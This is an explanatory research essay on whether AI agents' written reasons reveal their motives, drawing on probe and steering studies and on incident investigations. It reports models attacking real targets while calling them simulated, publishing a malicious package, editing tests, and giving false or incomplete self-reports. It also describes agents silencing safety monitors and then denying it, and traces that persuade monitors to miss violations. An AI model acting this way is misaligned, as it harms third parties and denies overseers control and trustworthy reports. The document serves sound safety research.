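In an AISI study from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's trace also revealed more than its output. In 65% of the relevant cases, the model presented benign work while reasoning about sabotage. Together with Young's finding that models mention hints far more often in their thinking than in their answers, this suggests that an agent's report is usually the worst evidence of its motive. The report is mainly useful for comparison with the trace, because the difference shows what the agent left out for its reader.

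### Asking the agent

Asking an agent directly makes it less likely to leave something out by accident. In its July 2026 study, AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. Many that did mention the action said it was allowed.

AISI notes that some of these models may have misunderstood the rules. But a model that knew the rules at the time and defended itself later could give the same answer. Such answers can also change. After one follow-up question, Claude Opus 4.7 dropped its claim that it was authorised.

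OpenAI has tried to make these answers more honest through training. In the method it described in December 2025, the model completes a request and then writes a separate "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. An agent that rewrote a test therefore loses no reward by admitting it. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations meant to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

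The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to admit 4.4 of every 20 violations, or 22%. The low figure is still an encouraging sign that agents will admit what they did. Training them to say why is harder. A grader can check "I rewrote the test" against the test file, but it has nothing to check "I rewrote it because it was outdated" against, so it may reward whichever reason sounds most honest.

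### Remembering a reason or working one out

When someone asks the coding agent why it changed the test, the model reads the transcript and writes a likely answer. "The test was outdated" is a likely answer for almost any programmer, and a model that had nothing to do with the run could have suggested it after reading the same files. The agent's explanation may therefore be a new inference about the run rather than a memory of the motive. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people also often explain their behaviour by whatever cause seems plausible to them.

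An agent could have some memory of why it took a workaround. While the original transcript is still in the model's context, the network can draw on what it computed at each earlier word, and some of that may reflect the real cause. But ordinary training doesn't reward the model for reporting it accurately. In long runs, the transcript may also be gone, because agents commonly compress their earlier work into a summary and continue from that.

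A model's answers about its actions can depend heavily on the text it is reading. Anthropic paused the record of Claude Mythos 5's attack at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of the answers acknowledged this possibility just before the transcript was compressed into a summary for the second time, but about 40% did just after. The model had taken the same actions in both cases but was reading a different account of them.

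The wording of a question also affects the answer. Anthropic found that the model often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?" When Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when it communicates with humans, but cautions that the effect isn't large. The promise of privacy could also imply that there is something to admit. Asking the same private question about a harmless run would help distinguish these explanations. If the model starts to admit harm there too, the promise is producing the admissions.

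A simple control for the method is to give the transcript to a model that didn't take part and ask it the same question. If that model's explanation predicts the agent's behaviour under changed conditions as well as the agent's own explanation does, the agent's answer has added nothing to the transcript.

### Answers that don't match the next action

An agent can also describe its situation correctly without revealing why it acts as it does. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in AISI's tests in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project run by a real person. They took a summary of the run from just before the attack and added facts showing that this person was real and had no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue its task, with another program generating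 the responses to its commands, or asked it about the person and the scope of the exercise.

With about four added facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. With 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run where it continued the task. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" cut the attacks to 3 in 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

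So if Mythos 5 had explained the attack by saying it thought nobody real was involved, the explanation would fail the test for a motive, because the model's answers changed with the evidence but the attacks continued. This could happen in at least two ways. The model may have held the belief all along without it affecting the plan, or it may not have considered the matter until someone asked, in which case the question created the belief it was supposed to measure. The second is quite plausible, since the models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

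The size of the gap also depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models (Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5). It would be a mistake to rely on any one question to find out what a model believes.

### How researchers read activations

Activations are appealing as evidence because a model doesn't produce them for a reader. But they are long lists of numbers, so researchers need a tool to interpret them, and the tool can introduce errors.

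The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from examples of two kinds, such as runs that end in "yes" and runs that end in "no", and look for a direction that separates them. One way is to subtract the averages:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = \cos(x, w)$$

Here $\mu_{\text{yes}}$ and $\mu_{\text{no}}$ are the average activations of the two groups, $x$ is a new activation, and the cosine measures how closely the direction of $x$ matches that of $w$. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for yes and (1, 1) for no, so $w$ is (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 1) would score about 0.93, and one of (1, 2) would score about 0.45. The first is therefore more likely to end in "yes".

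A probe picks up whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may not be what the researchers had in mind. If all the dishonest examples are about test files and the honest ones aren't, the probe may just detect test files. It can also find information that is present in the network but has no effect on what the model does. To check whether the information has an effect, researchers have to change the activation and see if the model's behavior changes, much as they change the facts in a situation edit.

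A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a paragraph of ordinary words, without needing such a pair of categories. An autoencoder learns to compress something and rebuild it from the compressed version, which in this case is text. The paragraph is easy to read, which is both an advantage and a danger. Anthropic warns that these tools can confabulate, so an investigator who distrusts the agent's explanation may be replacing it with another model's explanation that is just as fluent and no more reliable.

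The template lens is cruder. It averages the activations that precede a given word across a large body of text, then measures how closely the agent's activation resembles that average. A high score for "simulation" suggests that the agent represents something related to simulations. But a single word can't show whether the agent believes it is in a simulation, doubts that it is, or has just read the word in a file. With coding agents, "test" would be even more ambiguous, because it could mean an evaluation of the agent or the unit test it is editing.

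When the autoencoder and the lens point to the same concept, Anthropic considers that meaningful evidence. Such agreement helps guard against confabulation, but it doesn't show that the concept drove the action, because a concept can be active without doing so. On Claude Mythos 5, the tools gave only weak evidence of a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state.

### Decoding the answer before the reasoning starts

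Probes have given clearer results on the narrower question of whether a model's answer is settled before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small models yes-or-no questions on four subjects. They read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning, and used the subtraction above to predict the final answer.

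These are the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B. The AUC in the last column is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Question | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this historical statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
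| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst on the logic questions, where reasoning helped the model most. The model probably worked out part of the answer to those questions as it wrote. In the other four models, the AUC for logic was lower still, between 0.69 and 0.78. This agrees with the argument from necessity and with Jia and Mu's finding that planted errors mattered most on hard tasks.

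Cox and colleagues then tried to change the answers by steering, which means adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model writes:

$$\tilde{x}_t = x_t + \alpha w$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push, and $t$ runs over every token after the prompt. Pushing towards the wrong answer often made the model give it. As a control, the researchers pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to $w$. This flipped fewer answers, and its effect mostly levelled off around 50%, about the rate expected if the model were guessing.

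In one question about football, the model normally stated a true premise and answered correctly. When the experimenters steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support the wrong answer. In other cases, a steered model stated only true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. We know the steering changed these answers, but the model gave a different reason. This is similar to the hint tests, except that the hidden influence is a list of numbers that the model couldn't read in its prompt.

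The study gives less support to the idea that the model has fully settled on its answer before it reasons. The probe reads one moment before the reasoning, but the push continues through the whole text, so the flipped answers may come from disturbing the reasoning as it goes along. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and subject, which supports the idea that the answer is settled early. But when they supplied reasoning with a planted mistake, more than half the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. The early answer looks more like a strong leaning that the model keeps unless the text gives it a reason to change.

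It is also unclear how far this extends to agents. The five models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and were not reasoning models. When the researchers steered a reasoning model, neither kind of push flipped many answers. If a probe on a coding agent could predict the edit to the test before the agent had written that the test was outdated, that would be good evidence that the agent was already leaning toward the edit when it gave that reason, but it wouldn't show what caused the leaning.

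### Writing the code and being asked about it

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that read a coding agent's activations at different times. The HACKTRACE method scores the activations the model produces while it writes the code. The other method, a self-report probe, reads the activations after the code is finished, in an extra pass about honesty. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It had up to three turns to solve a programming problem, and in one version of the environment it could edit the visible tests as well as its solution.

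In that extra pass, the researchers append the question "Did you respond truthfully?", supply the answer "Yes" themselves, and read the activation at the end. The agent's internal state may differ depending on whether the "Yes" is true. One version attaches this exchange to the whole conversation, and another gives the network only the finished files. In the second version, the activation can't reflect a memory of why the agent wrote the code, because the network has only the information in the files, much like any other reviewer.

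HACKTRACE did best when Jiang and colleagues combined its activation scores with simple features of the final code and tests. It reached an average AUC of 0.997, meaning that given two attempts at the same problem, one with a shortcut and one without, it nearly always scored the one with the shortcut higher. It was more accurate than the self-report probes and faster, adding 8 milliseconds. Some of that accuracy may come from the file features, so the comparison alone doesn't show that activations during the act are more informative than activations afterwards. The version that uses only activations can flag a shortcut before the agent has finished writing.

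The study also shows how much a probe depends on its labels. The researchers trained some probes only on shortcuts that succeeded, so an agent that deleted one test and then failed another counted as a negative example. On problems with editable tests, these probes scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at identifying attempted shortcuts. A score of 0.133 is far worse than guessing, because it means the probe usually rates an honest attempt as more suspicious than a shortcut. When the labels covered every attempted shortcut, successful or not, the scores rose to between 0.962 and 0.998.

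None of these labels concerns motive. Another model, GPT-5.4, assigned most of them by looking at the files, the tests and the results of running them. In problems with editable tests, 98.2% of the labelled shortcuts involved modifying the tests. A detector could do very well on these problems by recognising that the network is changing a test, which anyone can see by opening the file. Detecting this early and with little compute is useful, but it does not explain why the agent made the change.

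To train a probe for motive, researchers would need runs whose motive they had established by other means. Situation edits could supply some of them. An experimenter could find some tasks on which an agent leaves the tests alone once hidden tests decide the score, and others on which the same agent leaves them alone once it can report failure. A probe trained to separate the two sets might detect the difference in motive. It might also detect some other difference between the tasks, so no one should rely on it until it works on new tasks where the experimenter has not yet tried the edits.

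## Reasons that excuse the act

An agent can also write a reason that, if true, would make a forbidden step acceptable. In 2026, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly attacked systems on the real internet while writing in its trace that the internet was a simulation, where an attack would hurt nobody. Investigators had to work out whether the model attacked because it believed this or wrote it because it was going to attack anyway.

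Mythos 5 was given a capture-the-flag exercise much like the one in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company. The prompt again described a fictional company and wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. By about its 30th action, Mythos 5 had reached the real internet with credentials it found in the exercise. A document in the exercise mentioned that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, so the model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it.

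Publishing took more than 1,300 further actions. The model tried many email providers and looked for a phone number, and for cryptocurrency to pay for one, before it found a disposable email service that PyPI accepted. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of the machines leaked its access credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

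### July's reading and its retraction

Anthropic disclosed this incident and two others on July 30, calling them closer to operational failures. It wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Its evidence for that belief was the trace. In September, Anthropic retracted this interpretation. It wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", adding that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

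The September assessment describes both biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. These problems have different implications for motive. Better reasoning would have stopped Mythos 5's attack if the attack depended on a false belief produced by biased reasoning, but if recklessness was enough to cause the attack, better reasoning would have changed only the reasoning trace.

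### Signs of a real internet

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. It showed each tool output from the run (the result of running a command or loading a page) to a separate instance of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question of whether it was real the other 27%.

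The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic asked the separate instances directly and nobody asked the model during the run. But this difference can explain only the 27% of cases where the model took no position. When it did take one, it called the evidence real less than 2% of the time.

The model in the run also had a respectable reason to expect a simulation, which was that the prompt had ruled out internet access. Suppose this made it 99% sure at the start, and suppose each output was twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After $n$ independent outputs, the odds that the internet is real are:

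$$\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 2^n$$

After seven outputs, a real internet is slightly more likely (128 to 99), and after ten it is about ten times as likely. Trust in the prompt could therefore explain why the model dismissed the first few signs, but not why it dismissed far more than that.

The agent explained away contrary evidence by assuming a larger simulation. When it found many real internet domains, it wrote, "This is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment." When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. A perfect replica would produce the same outputs as the real internet, so no output could count against the agent's belief. But such a replica was unlikely to begin with, because someone would have had to build copies of email providers, payment processors and PyPI for a single exercise.

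The model came closest to changing its mind at action 81, when it ran into PyPI's bot protection and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In the next action it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then concluded that the internet was fairly likely to be simulated. Without that conclusion, the rule it had just stated would have stopped it. After reaching the internet, it never tested the conclusion systematically.

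### What changed the words and what changed the act

Anthropic then edited the evidence and re-ran the model from two points, action 58, before it had done anything harmful, and action 67, just before it committed to the malicious package. The edits made the outputs look more clearly real or fake, for example by adding genuine or false certificate information. The model continued for five turns.

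Signs of a real system changed what the model wrote but hardly changed what it did. At action 67, they raised the share of runs in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%, whichever signs it saw. At action 58, the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed between roughly 74% and 89%. Signs of a fake system also made no clear difference to how often it acted, although they should have encouraged a model that was holding back for fear of doing harm. In one run, the model wrote that the package index looked real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

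A more explicit edit did change the model's behavior. When Anthropic added a line to one output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it searched for a simulated place to upload it.

These results fit together if the model was willing to act as long as a simulation was possible, like someone who will demolish a house unless they have proof that people are inside. The model might also have read the added line as limiting the scope of the exercise, because "not a replica" suggests that a host is off limits. To separate these explanations, Anthropic could tell the model that the host is real and that its owner has agreed to take part.

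Explicit reminders of scope also stopped the model but, as the earlier resampling results showed, they soon became less effective. Most of the drop came after a single intervening turn, which lowered the share of re-runs that stopped from 90% to 55%. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also affected how the model interpreted new evidence. But if the intervening turns came from the original run, they show the model continuing as though it had never read the reminder, and the resampled model may just have copied that behavior. Replacing those turns with harmless ones would show whether reminders become less effective with distance or because the model follows its earlier behavior.

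### Answers under questioning

The answers Anthropic got by pausing the run also changed as the attack went on. Shortly after the model committed to the package, about 88% of them acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The figure was about 60% until around action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package. Over the same period, the model was seeing more and more evidence that the internet was real.

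This is hard to explain as an initial mistake that the model never noticed. Anthropic takes the early answers to suggest that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful. But the question itself could have prompted the thought of harm, so the answers may overstate how aware the model was when it acted.

When the model admitted a small chance of harm, such as 10%, and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and asserted that its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When reminded that it had said it wouldn't take the step against a real target, it dismissed the 5% as a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%, though it had learned nothing new about the target.

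Anthropic points out that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of a belief. But a model with no settled belief could have guessed anew each time. The model admitted harm twice as often when Anthropic called the question private, which is compatible with either dishonesty or guessing. It also acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time right after a dangerous action and 17% after other actions, but that difference is too small to be strong evidence.

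There were weaker hints of the same kind in the activations. At 234 actions, the agent explicitly called the environment simulated in its trace. At 44 of these (19%), the output of the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the nearby text did. Activations associated with words like "probably" and "perhaps" were also slightly more common in sentences that called the environment simulated than in comparable ones (11.6% of positions against 8.2%). Some of the autoencoder's output is ambiguous. For example, it described the agent as confirming that a real Stripe payment page had loaded, but "real" might only mean that the page worked.

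The autoencoder also gave stable signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which the model called its actions harmless. One description was "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic's benign reading is that this may just restate the text, since the model was arguing that it was in a simulation and would probably have continued. This objection is serious because the autoencoder would probably describe a sincere argument in the same words. Anthropic could check by running the autoencoder on answers from an obviously simulated exercise, where the same argument would be honest.

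### A model that acted on what it wrote

In another incident, an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model reached the public internet and used about 50,000 tokens considering whether it was real. The model decided that it was in a sealed replica. It then assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets, tried to get into several and succeeded with one. At action 1,238 it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

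The ending suggests a model that really would not attack a company it knew to be real. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that point for up to 10 actions, however, it rarely backed off. Anthropic then changed either the company's details or the opening of the model's reasoning:

| Change at the point of recognition | Re-runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company details altered to look fictional | 0% |
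| Neutral prefill | 14% |
| Prefill asserting that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Prefill asserting that the situation is real | 100% |

The difference between the last two rows is the largest possible, so what the model had written about reality at this point in the run determined what it did next. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten doubts hardly affected models deciding whether to blackmail, but a prefilled conclusion makes it much harder for a model to carry on than a doubt does.

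The prefill shows how the sentence affects the model once it is in the trace, but not why the model so seldom wrote it. If writing that the situation was real always made the model back off, then the model wrote this in at most 5.5% of unedited re-runs, even though it could see the company's name.

Even at that low rate, the original ending need not have been a fluke, because the model had many chances to stop. If each block of 10 actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the chance of stopping within 200 actions would be $1 - 0.945^{20}$, or about 68%. Anthropic warns that the decisions may be correlated, in which case a model that continues once might continue indefinitely.

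The internal model's long deliberation was also biased, though less than Mythos 5's reasoning. A separate instance judged that 66% of the evidence pointed to the real internet. The model itself read 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Some of the evidence favoured a simulation, including a missing well-known public storage location and implausibly fast replies. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

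When asked about this afterwards, the model admitted at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of answers it changed its view and said the environment was real. Some of these concessions may be mere agreement, because the model was told that it had explained away one kind of evidence and then asked whether that was biased.

Anthropic also asked the model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it continued its task anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing its scope. Because the model judged for itself whether a target was real, it could continue while still claiming that it wouldn't attack a real one.

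The internal model and Mythos 5 differ less than the prefill results suggest. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation with only unambiguous signs of a real internet, the internal model read them correctly and never attacked the targets. It then always started looking for other targets that might be simulated, much as Mythos 5 sometimes looked for a simulated place to put its package. Both models stopped when the evidence ruled out the excuse, then looked for somewhere it would still apply. Anthropic describes no prefill experiment on Mythos 5, so it is unknown whether a written statement that the internet was real would have stopped that model too.

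### Excuses in training

To find out where such reasoning comes from, Anthropic searched the records of its reinforcement learning. A classifier flagged episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. For Mythos 5 it flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of episodes, depending on the stage of training. Anthropic sorted these into eight forms:

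| Form of excuse | Example from the model's reasoning | Share of flagged episodes |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests won't check this" | Force-quitting a program breaks an instruction, but only the final file counts for the grade | 42.1% |
| "Manufactured excuse to give up" | The task is infeasible; on reflection maybe not; no, impossible | 18.6% |
| "Answer-key guessing" | The correct answer is 7, but the key probably says 6, so answer 6 | 15.5% |
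| "Finding a loophole" | A shortcut is within the letter of the rules | 12.7% |
| "Explaining away failures" | An unexplained test failure must be an unrelated glitch | 10.5% |
| "This isn't real" | Inventing a card's verification number is fine in a simulated environment | 0.5% |
| "Rationalizing after the fact" | It is too late to undo a forbidden method, and technically the rule covered only scripts | 0.1% |
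| "Safety concern argued away" | A program with a security warning is only an image optimiser | 0.1% |

These excuses suggest different motives. "The tests won't check this" defends the act only on the grounds that it won't be penalised, and a model that gives an answer it thinks is wrong because the key probably contains it is attending to the grade. These two excuses make up 57.6% of the flagged episodes, and they are better evidence of score-seeking than anything Mythos 5 wrote on the real internet. Nearly a fifth of the episodes contain excuses for giving up, which we wouldn't expect from a model driven to complete tasks.

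A separate scan found the excuse from the incident in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, where the model called reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation. These episodes were concentrated in a group of tasks that used mock websites and applications. Some of these tasks could not be solved as intended because of a flaw. In one case, the model noted that using a colleague's credit card without clear authorisation might be financial misuse, then went ahead, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

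The model was right about the sandbox. Anthropic suggests that because so many training environments are simulations, its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would give only half of the error in the incident an innocent explanation. The model also inferred that aggressive acts are acceptable in a simulation, which is a dangerous rule for an agent that can't reliably tell when it is in one.

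Over training, the overall rate of flagged excuses fell in Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview, and stayed at roughly 2.5 to 3% in the other three models Anthropic examined. Anthropic takes the lack of any increase as a sign that its environments don't directly encourage such reasoning, and says it found no definitive root cause. But the classifier can only flag excuses that a model writes, so the rate would also fall if a model learned to take the same shortcuts without comment.

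### The maintainer who had to be an AI

Mythos 5 made similar arguments in the July 2026 AISI incident. AISI had run a cyber exercise 122 times across seven models, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) places the Mythos 5 cases in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

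In August, AISI could not say to what extent the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. A trace quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reads, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." Although the agent thought GitHub, the website that hosts the project, was probably real, it still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the evaluation, according to iTnews.

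The same shift appeared when Anthropic built simulated exercises that Mythos 5 could solve only by going out of scope. The model did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In 76% of those harmful runs it treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people for bots or actors. It never did severe harm while writing that both were real. The environments were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct and isn't evidence of bias.

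Järviniemi and colleagues had found that Mythos 5 attacked even when it said that doing so would harm real people. In AISI's follow-up study in October, they examined the quality of the model's justifications and compiled 15 types that they judged clearly invalid. In a common example, the model saw that the project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human who uses a coding assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence for either conclusion.

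All the models in this comparison gave some invalid justifications when asked whether the maintainer was real, and Mythos 5 gave them most often. Järviniemi and colleagues saw clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

If the models were just poor at weighing evidence, they should have made mistakes in both directions. The one-sided pattern is therefore better evidence of motivated reasoning than the number of bad arguments, but it has two other possible explanations. A model that had learned in training to expect simulations would also err in one direction, even with no stake in the answer. And because the maintainer really was human, reviewers would be less likely to judge a bad argument for that conclusion clearly invalid.

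Bad reasoning can look careful. In one simulated continuation, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should weigh the risk of harming real people, then listed evidence for and against the project being part of the exercise. As evidence against, it noted that the maintainer's projects were generic and had no link to the exercise. Someone who read only this list would probably have been reassured, but the model then investigated further, stated that the maintainer was simulated, and attacked.

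Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour in a simulated test as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. The advice seems right given an incident in which a model wrote that it was in a simulation when the people involved were real. According to The Indian Express, AISI cautions that written reasoning alone can't establish what drove a model's actions, and that doing so would take further experiments and more information about training.

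### Instructions reread as permission

Agents also make excuses during ordinary work, when nobody has asked them to attack anything. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes two agents inside OpenAI that, while doing routine engineering, weakened the monitoring meant to catch AI misbehaviour. Both considered in writing whether the monitoring should stay on.

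In one case, a user asked an agent not to post messages while it gathered material. The agent correctly decided that the request didn't cover automatic safety alerts, and a subagent (a second agent working under it) warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed its decision and had the alerts silenced. It truthfully told the user that it had sent no messages, but didn't mention silencing the alerts.

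In the other case, an agent had been instructed never to disable the monitor. When it passed the work to a subagent, it softened this to an instruction to monitor "as appropriate", and both agents then read the softer wording as permission to remove the monitor. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, the agent denied it.

An investigator who had only the subagent's trace might well conclude that the subagent sincerely believed the step was allowed, since its instruction was vague and its interpretation was not absurd. But the instruction was vague because the first agent had rewritten it. An excuse can therefore develop across several agents without any one trace showing all of it.

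OpenAI says it doesn't yet have "a satisfying explanation for this behavior". The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have a propensity to evade it in particular. To find out, OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations, resample how agents continue from the same point and probe their activations. A pair might use the same job and the same firm instruction, except that the instruction protects the monitor in one version and an unimportant component in the other. An agent that removes both equally often is being careless with instructions. The false denial is worrying under either explanation, but it came after the act, so it can't show why the agent removed the monitor.

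### Excuses that persuade a monitor

A written excuse can also mislead whoever checks the agent's work. Anthropic's offline monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after the event. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated and the activity permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, commands and outputs, the monitor flagged about 50%.

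Exame reports a similar result from an AISI test described in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a simulated security exercise in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. According to Exame, the system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the decline in detection. The trace may have persuaded the monitor, or the extra text may have distracted it. AISI also warns that models from the same family can share blind spots, so a model from another company might have missed fewer violations.

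These results are the opposite of OpenAI's early ones, in which access to the trace raised detection of test-cheating from 60% to 95%. The agents in that study wrote that they were going to hack, whereas Mythos 5 wrote that there was nothing to worry about. Access to the trace helps a monitor when the agent admits what it is doing, but can make the monitor less accurate when the agent defends the act and the monitor doesn't check the defence.

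Hiding the trace from monitors would not solve the problem. In the internal research model's incident, Anthropic's monitor flagged nothing without the trace, perhaps because the actions alone didn't reveal that anyone real was being harmed. It caught the incident only because the model eventually noticed the harm and wrote about it. One option is to run the monitor both with and without the trace and take either alarm seriously, though this would produce more false alarms. A monitor could also check the excuse itself. Separate instances of Mythos 5 judged most of the tool outputs to be real when they saw them without the agent's account, so a monitor that read them the same way might have too.

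### Error, momentum, drive or pretence

The most direct test of a task-completion drive involved the internal research model. Anthropic changed the model's instructions so that it could end the exercise without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. In re-runs from the point where the model found that its target was down, it ended the exercise within four turns every time. In re-runs from the point where it was deliberating about reality, it did so within 10 turns 40% of the time. A model with some further use for the machines it attacked would have had little reason to leave, but one that wanted a good score might have left because the instructions ruled out a penalty.

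An incident from January 2026 provides similar evidence, though not from an experiment. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the exercise, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, harvested credentials and read someone's personal information. The model never mentioned a simulation in its trace. It treated the machines as part of the exercise, which is closer to Opus 4.7's excuse than to Mythos 5's. Because the excuse varies much more between models than the behaviour does, its wording is unlikely to be the main cause of the behaviour.

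AISI likewise concluded that its agent was fundamentally trying to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. But AISI also saw the behaviour in others where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the behaviour doesn't require a task that seems impossible. A drive to finish also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse than other models also trained to complete tasks.

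The momentum explanation has the same weakness. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to other models at action 67, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always held back on the next turn, and most of the others did so more than half the time. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of re-runs. Kumari reports a similar comparison for the AISI incident in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, where Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays and three other models did so in 0 to 13%. As with the Opus 4.7 transcript, inheriting the earlier steps evidently doesn't lead every model to continue. Momentum probably explains more about why Mythos 5 stopped acknowledging harm as the run went on than about why it chose the plan.

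Sincere error best explains the early part of the run, when the prompt had ruled out internet access and the model had seen few signs to the contrary. It can't explain why the attack rate stayed the same when better evidence changed what the model wrote. Most of the results fit the explanation that a disposition to finish the task influenced what the model concluded, and that this conclusion then let the model attack a real target while keeping its rule against doing so. If so, the stated reason was part of the cause even though it was false and poorly supported, and an investigator would be equally wrong to dismiss it or to take it at face value.

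Knowing pretence would also require that the model represented the internet as real and wrote the opposite for effect. Its private answers and the activation results leave this open, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone in its reasoning, and no attempt to conceal what it had done. The agent in AISI's incident did deceive people, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier GitHub activity to look harmless. But the people it deceived were ones it had called personas, so the deception tells us little about whether the trace was honest. A model writing its trace to fool a reader would also have had good reason to leave out the remark that PyPI smelled like the real internet.

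## How training changes what agents write

An agent's written reasons can stop reflecting its motive even if the agent never tries to mislead anyone. Reinforcement learning makes text that came before a high reward more likely, and developers usually base the reward on the result. So training can change either the agent's written reasons or its behaviour without changing the other.

### Penalising the admission

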